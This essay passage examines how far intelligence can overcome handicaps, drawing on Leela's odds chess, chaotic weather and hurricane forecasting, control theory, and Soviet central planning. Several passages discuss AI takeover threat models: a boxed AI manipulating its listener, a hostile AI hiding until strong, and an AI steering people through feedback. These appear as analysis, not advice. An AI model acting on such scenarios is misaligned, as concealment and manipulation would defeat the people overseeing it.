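Most engines choose moves by assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. When an engine is a queen down, every move loses under that assumption, so the search gives little basis for preferring a difficult trap to a passive move. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the odds bots, found that more thinking time could even make the engine Leela play worse. In *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2025), a forum discussion, he explains that searching deeper "just convinces the engine that everything is hopeless". It then picks the move that would last longest against another engine.

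The developers dealt with this partly through training. They started with a strong existing network and had it play a piece down against other networks trained to imitate people. The two sides never swapped roles, so the network learned to predict strong moves from one side and humanlike moves from the other. Each network needed between 100,000 and 500,000 games, according to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

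They also changed the search. Leela explores continuations one position at a time and puts more effort into replies that turn out well for the side making them. With enough effort, it usually finds the opponent's best reply and then treats it as the move the opponent will play. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to stop this narrowing partway.

Suppose Leela is evaluating a sacrifice. In its first ten tries at the opponent's reply, the search picks an obvious capture six times, a retreat three times and an odd-looking king move once. The program then freezes these proportions. However much longer it searches, it gives the king move a one-in-ten chance, even if that is the only reply that wins. If Leela's expected score is 0.6 after the capture or the retreat and 0 after the king move, the sacrifice is worth 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, which beats a safe move worth 0.2. An ordinary search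 would find that the king move wins, value the sacrifice at zero and choose the safe move.

Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent. Examining more positions helped only when the engine had a realistic model of its opponent. The ordinary search won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. With the frozen proportions, the search won 58% at 800 positions and 82% at 20,000.

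Leela also avoids exchanging pieces, because a fixed deficit matters more when fewer pieces are left. Kaufman points out that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. Exchanges also simplify the position, so the human is less likely to overlook something.

A player who plays for mistakes can be exploited. Lichess, the free website where the bots play, explains this with rock-paper-scissors. Nobody can exploit a player who chooses at random, but that player gains nothing from an opponent who always picks rock. Switching to paper wins more, until the opponent switches to scissors. People have found some weaknesses in Leela. It will usually accept a draw by repetition even when it is far behind, and Pablo Restrepo, an amateur, drew three rook-odds games by blocking the position and moving a piece back and forth. Still, in 14 games he drew five and won none.

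### The ceiling set by perfect play

Chess is a finite game with no hidden information and no luck, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. A player's move can preserve that result or make it worse for them, but never improve it, because the result already assumes their best move. A lost position stays lost until the opponent makes a mistake. Nobody has calculated the result of the starting position without White's queen, but it is almost certainly a win for Black. If so, a superintelligence playing White would lose every game against a perfect opponent.

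A simple model shows why Leela could still do well against people from a losing position. Suppose the human needs n moves to finish the game and has a chance e of throwing away the win on each move. The chance of making no such mistake is (1 − e)^n. At queen-for-knight odds, beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Over 70 moves, a player with a 1% chance of error per move keeps the win about 49% of the time. This falls to 12% if the chance of error is 3%, and rises to 93% if it is 0.1%. Leela can raise e by complicating the position and raise n by prolonging the game, but it will still lose to an opponent who never makes such a mistake.

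The model is crude because a player who is a queen ahead can survive several mistakes, and some moves are much harder than others. But the games in Jerusalem fit its general pattern. Lichess scores each player's accuracy by comparing their moves with an engine's. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with a score below 97%, and some players lost with scores of 90–92%.

The value of a piece depends on the player's skill. Kaufman estimated that a knight is worth around a thousand Elo points to an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who loses pieces so often that one more makes little difference.

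It is unclear how much better than Leela a superintelligence would do with the same missing pieces. The LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* guesses that there is moderate but not huge room for improvement. Leela learned from a model of human players in general, and a better version could study one opponent's past games to predict their mistakes. The post's guess may be too low, because Leela's odds play improved by hundreds of points in about a year, when the engine was already far stronger than any human at ordinary chess.

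### Odds chess in arguments about AI

Some writers have used chess to argue that intelligence cannot overcome every disadvantage. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimated that AlphaZero, the engine on which Leela is modelled, would play at a rating of about 1,500 without its queen, so a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it reliably. But in blitz, Leela now breaks even without its queen against players of nearly international master strength, so the estimate was roughly 900 points too low for blitz. A grandmaster with an hour to think would probably still win.

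Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared people fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, titotal, the physicist who criticised the webcam argument, played with extra pieces against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. Titotal, whose estimated rating was about 1,100, won nine games out of ten with an extra queen, but took about 50 games to get a first win with an extra rook. Titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too large for any intelligence to overcome, and that people working with a weaker but controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one.

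However, Stockfish was not built for such games. It plays as if its opponent were perfect, and its developers had not trained it to start a queen down. Leela would beat a player of titotal's strength almost every time, even starting without its queen. So the experiment measured both the value of a queen and Stockfish's weakness at odds chess.

Titotal's broader conclusion still holds, because a large enough handicap lets a weak player beat a strong engine. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games, beat Leela within about ten attempts when it started without both bishops and both knights. But the handicap needed was larger than the Stockfish games suggested, and it might have to be larger still against an engine that plays better with missing pieces.

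*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* recommends that people who assume a structural advantage usually beats intelligence play Leela, but says the games do little to settle whether researchers could safely contain a powerful AI and use its work. It also warns that the online statistics may overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, and many copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse.

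### Hidden information and new pieces

Planning is easier in chess than in a real conflict in some ways. Leela sees every piece, and its developers could give it hundreds of thousands of practice games under exactly the rules it would face. An AI in a real conflict would have to act on incomplete information and could not rehearse the same conflict with the same people. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that AI could take over by playing "3-dimensional chess".

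Chess also understates the options a planner would have in a real conflict. A player who is a rook down cannot buy another rook, recruit the opponent's pieces or postpone the game until the sides are even, whereas an AI might earn money, recruit people or invent a useful technology. Titotal accepts that secrets, betrayals and a wider choice of strategies would favour the more intelligent side. Secrecy may matter most, because it could let an AI choose when the conflict starts. Titotal imagines people discovering a hostile AI early, while they still have a huge advantage in resources. A commenter replies that such an AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest.

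People could change the game too, by cutting off the AI's power or using other AI systems against it. We can't infer from chess which side would gain more from being able to do this. We can learn from it, though, that a material advantage is worth less to someone who doesn't know how to use it.

The chess comparison is weakest where the planner has no opponent. Leela can recover from a missing rook because its human opponents make mistakes. A planner limited by a slow chemical reaction and too few reactors has no opponent's mistakes to exploit, so it can gain only by using the reactors better than people do or by building more.

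## Weather and hurricane forecasts

Physicists have known the equations for moving air, heat and moisture since the nineteenth century, but nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris six weeks from today. The main reason is chaos, meaning that small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially until they change the outcome. Forecasters also can't make up for missing information by exploiting an opponent's mistakes, as a player in a game sometimes can.

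The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across chaos in 1961, when he restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506. The new run followed the old one closely at first, but by the second simulated month the two no longer resembled each other.

### The prediction horizon

Amodei's example of an error that doubles every day is one case of a general formula. Suppose a forecast starts with an error δ, and the error grows at a rate λ, so that after a time t it is δe^(λt). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest error its user can tolerate. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

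T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every two days, their growth rate λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. If a wind forecast starts with an error of 0.5 metres per second and becomes useless when the error reaches 8, the error can double four times, so the forecast is useful for T = 8 days. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days. Adding another 20 days would require another thousandfold improvement.

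A more intelligent forecaster could reduce δ by extracting more information from the same instruments. It could also improve its model of the atmosphere, which the formula assumes is already perfect. But thinking would not change λ, which is a property of the atmosphere.

Some systems have much shorter forecast horizons. Heninger (2023) calculated that uncertainty about the position of a pinball grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After 12 bounces, an initial uncertainty the size of an atom has grown as large as a bumper. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

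### Lorenz's two-week limit

The formula may overestimate how far ahead weather can be predicted, because it uses one growth rate for errors of every size. Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow faster. A gust changes within minutes and a thunderstorm within an hour or so, while a storm system a thousand kilometres across takes days. An error about a gust soon leads to an error about a thunderstorm, and eventually about the whole storm system. Better instruments confine the initial error to smaller features, but errors in small features spread to larger ones very quickly.

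In the kind of turbulence Lorenz considered, each time instruments halve the size of the smallest detail they can measure, the forecast gets longer, but by only about 0.63 times as much as it did with the previous halving. If the first halving adds one day, the second adds 0.63 days and the third 0.40, and the total gain never exceeds about 2.7 days no matter how many halvings follow. Under the simple formula, each halving of the error would add the same amount, so the total could grow without limit.

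People usually put the limit on predicting the real atmosphere at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who had found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model. Lorenz later accepted that his 1969 model left out important atmospheric processes. In more realistic simulations since then, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All of these figures come from models, so the atmosphere's actual limit may differ slightly.

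### Testing the limit with machine learning

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. They began with the recorded state of the atmosphere on a date in 2020, ran a forecast, and compared it with the weather that followed. They calculated how each number in the starting conditions had contributed to the error, adjusted the numbers slightly, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this many times, first fitting two days of weather and then gradually longer periods, up to 32 days.

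Across 732 starting times, adjusting the starting conditions cut the average error ten days ahead by 86%. In a smaller set of forecasts, with adjustments fitted to the full 32 days, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days and were still detectably better than the unadjusted ones at 33 days. Vonich and Hakim reason that no starting conditions should have worked this well if small errors made the weather unpredictable after two weeks.

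But the method requires data on the weather it is supposed to predict, so nobody can use it to forecast the month ahead. The adjustments may have compensated for flaws in GraphCast as well as errors in the measurements. To check this, Vonich and Hakim ran a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, from the adjusted starting conditions. The adjustments reduced its error at four days by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the benefit was specific to GraphCast.

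Another reason for caution is that fitting a forecast to two weeks of real weather gives it new observations from those weeks. Forecasts fitted to only the first 14 days kept some advantage until about day 30, but after day 14 their errors grew much as an ordinary forecast's errors do early on. A forecaster who restarted the forecast partway through with new observations would see something similar.

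*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI models are an awkward test of Lorenz's argument. Tiny errors grow especially fast in detailed physical simulations, but not in these models. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which leave out most small and fast features of the weather. To test the idea, they trained 12 AI models of the same design on records of a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, varying how complete the records were. The model trained on the complete record reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but it was about seven times worse at forecasting the slow variables than the model trained on only those variables, recorded at long intervals.

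The researchers found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions with time steps of different lengths. The version with 24-hour steps makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the version with one-hour steps, in which tiny errors grow much faster.

A model without Lorenz's fast-growing errors might well be predictable further ahead than the real atmosphere is. Vonich and Hakim answer that they compared their forecasts with real weather, and suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large scales only weakly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn against assuming that an AI model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a physical simulation. The question is still open, and regular forecasts made without hindsight that stayed accurate for a month would be much stronger evidence that the limit is wrong.

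According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, an older calculation estimated that forecasting the weather from past records alone would require about 10^30 years of data. Today's AI models make forecasts after training on about 40 years. The calculation assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn how weather changes from one state to another, and can apply what they learn from one region to a similar event elsewhere. The estimate therefore described a limit on one method, not on every possible planner.

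### Correcting forecasts with new observations

Weather centres update their forecasts several times a day, so nobody has to rely on one from two weeks ago. Each time, they combine their latest forecast with new measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. Meteorologists call this estimate an analysis, and the next forecast starts from it.

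When forecasters combine a forecast with a new measurement, they give more weight to the more reliable one. Suppose the last forecast puts the wind over a town at 10 metres per second, with a typical error of 2, and an instrument reads 13, with a typical error of 1. Weights are proportional to the inverse square of the typical error, so the reading counts four times as much as the forecast. The combined estimate is 12.4, with a typical error of about 0.9, slightly smaller than the instrument's. A good forecast therefore makes each new measurement more useful, but without new measurements its errors would keep growing.

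### What AI has added to hurricane forecasts

Hurricanes have been hard to forecast because they required two kinds of model. Large-scale winds steer a storm, so predicting its track requires a model of the whole globe. A storm's intensity, meaning its highest sustained wind speed, seemed to depend on fine detail around the core, which only computationally intensive regional models could simulate.

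*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, August 2026) describes a single AI model, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, that predicts both. The model learned from decades of global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 storms. It predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours, and so on up to 15 days. Random variation inside the network makes each run different. If 200 of 1,000 runs bring hurricane-force winds to a town, the forecast probability is 20%.

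Google DeepMind's AI cyclone model had an average track error of 230 kilometres five days ahead for storms in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 kilometres for the leading conventional global system. Three days ahead, its intensity forecasts were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised US regional model. The company's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes the average gain as an extra day of lead time, with three-day forecasts now as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. At the pace of the past twenty years, that improvement would have taken about a decade.

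None of this required better instruments. The model's grid points are about 28 kilometres apart, much farther than those of regional models. Alet and colleagues conclude that coarse data contain more information about intensity than meteorologists had recognised. Part of the old limit therefore came from how people used the data. A superintelligence might extract more information from the same data, though nobody knows how much more.

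*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports the model's results for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. The model's track errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, with the biggest advantage five days ahead. Its intensity forecasts were only about as accurate as the official ones, and the best intensity forecasts came from a blend of several models that corrects each for its known biases.

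Hurricane Isaias, which hit Florida in October, fitted this pattern. Conventional models first predicted that the storm would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the Florida Panhandle from the start, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). But DeepMind's model predicted the storm's strength less well than the Center's blended forecast did. Isaias was the season's only Atlantic hurricane, according to *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026). The eastern Pacific had ten, so its season is a better test of the model.

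Conventional models are still useful. When Alet and colleagues added the AI model to the Center's existing blends, track forecasts improved by 28% on average and intensity forecasts by 6%. At long range, the AI model predicted intensity less accurately than the existing blend, so conventional models still contributed something there.

Human forecasters also smooth out sudden changes. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed near Hawaii in September, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than anyone else's, but its early predictions changed a lot from one run to the next. Lowry explains that the Center accepts slightly less accuracy in exchange for steadier forecasts, because officials have to decide on large evacuations and cannot keep reversing them.

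The AI model also depends on other people's observations. It starts from an analysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and its forecasts arrive about six and a half hours after the time the analysis describes. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) quotes Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center, who says specialists matter more than ever because an algorithm "doesn't look at live aircraft and satellite data". Future systems may soon do so, as Alet and colleagues want them to take in raw observations directly, but people would still have to collect those observations with aircraft and satellites.

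### Controlling a system without a long forecast

Forecasters cannot move a hurricane, so a better forecast can only help people prepare. Other planners can act on what they are predicting, so a short-range forecast may be enough. For example, people can keep a broomstick balanced on their palm by watching it and moving their hand, even though nobody can predict which way it will be leaning a minute from now.

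Control theorists have worked out the minimum information such a task requires. Suppose a device drifts away from its target, and its distance from the target quadruples every second. If the controller can locate the device to within a range of 1 metre, a second later the range is 4 metres. A sensor that sends one bit, indicating which half of the range the device is in, narrows it to 2 metres. That is still twice the original range, so the controller eventually loses track of the device. Two bits bring the range back to 1 metre, and three reduce it to half a metre. To shrink the range over time, the controller needs more than log₂ 4 = 2 bits per second.

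The data-rate theorem extends this to any linear system, meaning one in which doubling a deviation doubles its effects. Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, published general versions in 2004. Such a system may drift in several independent ways, each with its own growth factor a per time step. To keep the system in check, feedback must arrive at a rate R, in bits per step, that satisfies

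R > Σ log₂|a|

where the sum runs over the unstable factors, those with |a| greater than 1. A system with factors of 4, 2 and 0.5 needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The factor of 0.5 adds nothing, because that deviation shrinks without any help.

More intelligence cannot lower this minimum for a given system, but a poor controller may need much more feedback than the minimum. A planner who can rebuild the system may be able to reduce *a*, as shipbuilders do when they give a boat a keel. The theorem also assumes that the controller is strong enough to make the corrections. In the earlier weather example, controlling an error that doubles every two days would take just over half a bit of feedback per day. But the atmosphere is nonlinear and can drift in an enormous number of ways, so the theorem is only a rough guide to controlling it.

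In 2000, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a related result about how much a plan can reduce uncertainty about the state of a system. The best plan that uses feedback can reduce this uncertainty more than the best plan that doesn't, but the difference in bits is at most the number of bits the feedback supplies about that state.

A controller that had to turn off eight switches, each set on or off at random, would face 256 possible arrangements, or eight bits of uncertainty. If it could only flip switches, flipping them without looking would leave every arrangement equally likely. Looking at three switches would give it three bits of information, enough to turn those three off and leave 32 possible arrangements, or five bits of uncertainty. If it had a master lever that turned every switch off, it wouldn't need to look at all. The amount of feedback a planner needs therefore depends on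 the actions it can take.

### Whether chaos would hold back a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to question the assumption that a superintelligence would far outperform people at almost everything. People may already perform a task nearly as well as possible because it is very easy, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do it well. Heninger and Johnson put long-range forecasts of chaotic systems among the very hard tasks. Every measurement has some error, and quantum effects set a minimum that no instrument can get below. Chaos amplifies this error until the forecast is worthless.

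Heninger and Johnson extend the argument to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions. If chaos in the whole brain amplifies tiny uncertainties until they affect behaviour, even a superintelligence could not always predict how a person would respond, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. Heninger and Johnson think this is likely for some important kinds of behaviour, but accept that nobody has settled how much chaos matters in the whole brain.

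AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to a type of story about an AI locked in a box. The AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet, which starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow. This plan is open-loop, because the AI can neither observe the chain nor intervene in it. If the events are chaotic, the AI's initial uncertainty grows at every step, so it would have little reason to expect the result it wanted.

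Chaos leaves some things predictable. July in Paris will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can forecast the temperature there on a particular day next July. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, though a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed.

Critics mostly accept the mathematics of chaos but doubt that it matters much for planning. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter writes that an AI asked to solve problems would produce plans that "do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". The forum post *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that chaos limits a superintelligence but would not stop it from outsmarting humanity.

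Pinball players cannot predict the ball a dozen bounces ahead, but good players keep it in play for minutes by watching it and hitting it back. They also bring it to rest on a raised flipper, which makes the next shot much easier to aim. Someone trying to manipulate another person can likewise listen to each answer before deciding what to say next. Unpredictable behaviour would protect people better against an AI that could send only one message than against one that could keep talking to them.

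This reply works only if the planner can see the result of an action and correct its errors before they grow too large for it to fix. Evacuating a large stretch of coast can take days, so officials need a forecast that reaches at least that far ahead, and a better forecast that arrives after the evacuation is of little use. In politics and business, the results of a decision may take years to appear.

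A planner also needs enough influence over the system. Chaos magnifies small changes, so a superintelligence might be able to steer a hurricane with a few small pushes days in advance, but only if it knew which push leads to which outcome. It could therefore aim only as far ahead as it could forecast. The pushes would also have to make more difference than the errors in its measurements.

A planner that cannot forecast or steer a storm can still choose a method that requires neither. Engineers cannot predict the year a hurricane will hit a particular town, but they can design houses that will withstand one whenever it comes. Building these houses still takes concrete, builders and time.

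## Soviet economic planning

For more than sixty years, the Soviet government tried to decide centrally how much of nearly everything the country would make. It owned the factories, set their targets and allocated their materials. This was the largest test so far of planning with poor feedback. The feedback was poor because the government relied on reports from the same managers it rewarded for meeting their targets. The system industrialised the country quickly but never got rid of shortages. Economists disagree about what caused the shortages, and greater intelligence would remove only some of the causes.

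### How Gosplan balanced a plan

The Soviet government created Gosplan, its State Planning Committee, in 1921. Gosplan's main tool was the material balance, which compared the expected supply of one product, such as coal, with its expected uses. To estimate the uses, planners multiplied each industry's output target by a norm, the amount of coal it was allowed per unit of output. If uses exceeded supply, planners could cut some allocations, raise the target for coal or plan a new mine. Kushnirsky (1982), who spent almost 14 years at one of Gosplan's research institutes, reports in *Soviet Planning* that the 1981 plan needed more than 2,000 balances and that staff still did thousands of calculations by hand.

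A change in one balance affected many others. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for pit props and machinery. To give builders another 100 tonnes of steel, the planners need 50 more tonnes of coal. Mining that coal takes 5 tonnes of steel, which takes another 2.5 tonnes of coal, and so on. The corrections get smaller, and the extra output settles at about 105.3 tonnes of steel and 52.6 tonnes of coal.

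Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed, adds up all these rounds at once. If d lists the amounts wanted for final use, A is the table of inputs per unit of output, and x lists the total output of each product, then

x = Ax + d, so x = (I − A)⁻¹d

where I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. Planners working by hand usually corrected only the direct suppliers, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (2016), a data scientist's account based on two books about Soviet planning. In the example, they would order 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal. The mines would use 5 tonnes of the steel, leaving the builders 5 tonnes short. Across thousands of products, gaps like this left factories idle.

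Gosplan tried to use input-output tables for a long-term plan in 1972–73, with ministries supplying the coefficients. But each coefficient was an average for a whole industry, so the ministries had to recalculate the coefficients whenever Gosplan changed a target. Kushnirsky reports that Gosplan thought the gains did not justify the effort.

Planners also saved work by grouping products. There were thousands of types of steel tube, but the plan often gave only a total tonnage for a few broad classes. Tonnage was only a proxy for what customers needed. Factories could reach a given tonnage more easily with thick tubes, so they made too many of them, and thin tubes were always scarce.

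### Kantorovich and linear programming

Balancing shows whether a plan is consistent, but many plans may be, and some produce far more than others. In the late 1930s the Leningrad mathematician Leonid Kantorovich found a way to choose the best one, now called linear programming. Kantorovich (1939) applied it to factory problems such as dividing work among machines, reducing scrap and choosing fuels.

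Suppose two mills each work a ten-hour shift, and the plan calls for equal amounts of thick and thin tube. The new mill makes 6 tonnes an hour of either kind. The old mill makes 4 tonnes an hour of thick tube but only 1 of thin. If each mill makes equal amounts of both, the new one produces 30 tonnes of each and the old one 8, for a total of 38 of each. If the old mill makes only thick tube, it produces 40 tonnes. The new mill can then make 50 tonnes of thin tube and 10 of thick, which brings the total to 50 tonnes of each, almost a third more.

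The solution also shows what each resource is worth. An extra hour at the new mill would add 3 tonnes of each kind of tube, and an extra hour at the old one would add 2. Economists call such values shadow prices. A planner can use them to see where another worker or machine would help most, even if nobody has bought or sold an hour at either mill.

The method was useful even without computers. Kantorovich and Zalgaller's *Calculation of rational stock cutting* (1951) describes how the method helped a railway wagon works cut steel sheets with less waste. Economists later applied it to the steel industry, where about 60,000 customers ordered 10,000 products from 500 producers. They had modest success, but officials kept some inefficient factories open for political reasons.

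Kantorovich wanted to plan the whole economy this way. In his Nobel lecture, *Mathematics in Economics* (1975), he said that computers could quickly solve problems with up to hundreds of thousands of variables. But he admitted that nobody had yet found an effective way to apply the method to national planning. The data were often missing or contained large errors, and the people supplying them needed a personal incentive to report accurately.

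### Why managers misled the planners

A factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20% to 50% of basic salary. Gosplan also based its norms largely on past performance, so a factory that did well one year could expect a harder target the next. Linz explains in *Material Balances* that managers therefore asked for more materials than they needed and reported less capacity than they had. The spare capacity protected them if a delivery didn't arrive or Moscow suddenly raised the target.

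In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) found examples of hidden reserves in the records of Communist Party investigators. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with equipment it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan used undeclared land to make its yields look higher. Few such cases came to light, perhaps because hidden reserves worked so well.

Managers without enough reserves sometimes reported output they had not produced. On 31 August 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, but it did not finish the August work until 15 September. By the end of September, it still had 44% of that month's plan to complete. The regional party secretary told the director to catch up quietly by 5 October. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3% of the September plan, but it did not complete that plan until 15 October. The fraud probably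 came to light because the factory won third prize in a national competition, and workers who knew the prize was undeserved complained.

The fraud averaged 25% of the plan in cases that went to trial in 1946–47 and 22% in party investigations covering 1943 to 1962. These were probably among the more serious cases, so the averages are a poor guide to typical factories. The party investigations implicated five people on average, often including local officials who were supposed to check the reports. Customers often helped to hide shortfalls too, so comparing a seller's report with a buyer's did not necessarily expose them.

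In the 1970s the government tried a bonus formula that rewarded honest forecasts. Suppose a manager earns 2 roubles for each unit promised, plus 1 for each unit produced above the promise, and loses 3 for each unit below it. If the factory can make 100 units, the manager earns 200 roubles by promising 100, but 180 by promising either 80 or 120 and making 100. An honest promise therefore earns the most that year. But if Gosplan uses this year's 100 units as the starting point for next year's target, the manager may still gain by hiding capacity.

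### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan rationally, because it would have no market prices for machines, materials and land. Someone deciding whether to build a railway has to compare the steel, coal and labour it would use with what those resources could produce elsewhere. Tonnes and hours cannot be added together, so the comparison needs prices. Mises thought that machines, materials and land could have meaningful prices only if private owners traded them.

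In 1936 the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board would announce a price for steel, and managers would choose the cheapest way to produce their goods at that price. The board would raise the price if managers wanted more steel than there was and lower it if steel piled up. This is a closed-loop plan, with shortages and surpluses as the feedback. In an essay published in 1967, Lange argued that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second and that the market looked old-fashioned by comparison.

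Friedrich Hayek had already made an objection that faster computers do not answer. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that nobody could give the planners all the facts their equations required. Much of what makes an economy work is knowledge of particular places and moments, such as a shipper's knowledge of which boats are about to leave half empty. It is spread among millions of people, and no single mind holds it all. Prices allow people to benefit from it without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine start using less. (People have since used Hayek's point to argue that an AI project working in isolation could not pull far ahead of the rest of the world.)

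Hayek's argument covers two kinds of knowledge that a planner lacks. The first is knowledge someone already has, such as what the shipper knows about the boats, which a planner could learn by asking or by tracking them. The second is knowledge nobody has yet, such as how well a new kind of shoe will sell before customers have seen it.

### Shalizi's calculation

Even with perfect data and an agreed goal, a planner would still have to calculate the plan. The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated how long that would take in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). The best general algorithms for linear programming came with a guarantee that the number of steps would grow no faster than

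(m + n)^(3/2) n² log(1/ε)

where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planner will accept. If m grows in proportion to n, the time grows roughly as n^3.5.

A 1983 estimate put the number of distinct Soviet products at 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing separately. Commercial software in 2012 could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But the plan also has to treat coats in Smolensk and coats in Moscow as different goods, because people need coats where they live. With 1,000 locations, the problem has 12 billion variables and takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long to solve, which is about a thousand years. Distinguishing goods by date as well, which matters for food and winter clothing, would make it take even longer.

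Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because the time depends on the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Relaxing the error from one part in 10,000 to one part in 100 only halves the time. As far as anyone knew, calculating just the prices and letting factories trade at them would be about as hard as calculating the whole plan.

The formula behind the thousand-year figure gives an upper bound that covers even the hardest possible problem, so the figure is not a firm prediction. Practical problems often take far less time than such bounds allow. For example, the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, can take exponentially long on specially constructed problems, but businesses have used it successfully for decades.

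An algorithm can also take advantage of the fact that almost every entry in a real economy's input table is zero, since a product may need hundreds of direct inputs but not millions. Shalizi replies that this does not split the problem into separate parts, because every industry needs labour and no one can work in two factories at once.

Planners can still take advantage of industries being partly separate. In 1960 George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a method in which a central program sets provisional prices for shared resources, smaller programs plan each industry at those prices, and the central program then revises the prices. The method resembles Lange's planning board, except that the trial and error happens inside a computer before anyone builds anything. Kantorovich called it brilliant in his Nobel lecture. Nobody knows how much time it would save in planning a whole country's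 economy.

Algorithms have also improved. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song proved that a linear program with n variables can be solved in time that grows roughly as n^2.37. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in the number of variables multiplies the time by about 13 million, so one second becomes five months. Their algorithm is too cumbersome to run on real plans, but it shows that the exponent of 3.5 was a limit of the methods available in 2012. If the time grew only in proportion to n, one second would become 17 minutes, and a planner could not expect to do much better because it has to read the data.

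Today's largest supercomputers perform roughly ten million times as many operations per second as a desktop computer did in 2012. If the work divided perfectly among their processors, even the thousand-year computation would take only about an hour. But Shalizi (2012), replying to critics in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, warns that the work would not divide so easily. Large speed-ups from parallel computing require the table of constraints to have a special structure, which he sees no reason to expect in an economy.

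### Fixed costs and Gwern's reply

Linear programming assumes that the thousandth pair of shoes takes the same resources as the first. But many real activities have fixed costs, and some can't be divided. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even if it carries one passenger, and a planner can't schedule half a flight. Shalizi points out that no general algorithm can solve problems of this kind efficiently.

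The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such results put little practical limit on AI. They usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, which a planner rarely needs. No known method quickly finds the shortest route through every set of cities, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. A planner can also use more computers or change the problem, for instance by putting markers on a warehouse floor for a robot that sees poorly.

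Gwern's argument about approximate answers, which was not written about economic planning, is more useful for problems with fixed costs, where giving up the last fraction of a percent can save an enormous amount of computing. It does not help with Shalizi's original calculation, which already allows for error. A planner also doesn't have to find the best possible plan to outperform a market. Shalizi notes that fixed costs stop markets from reaching the best outcome too.

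None of this gives the planner the facts it lacks. A route-finding program starts with a complete list of cities, whereas Gosplan had false reports about its factories.

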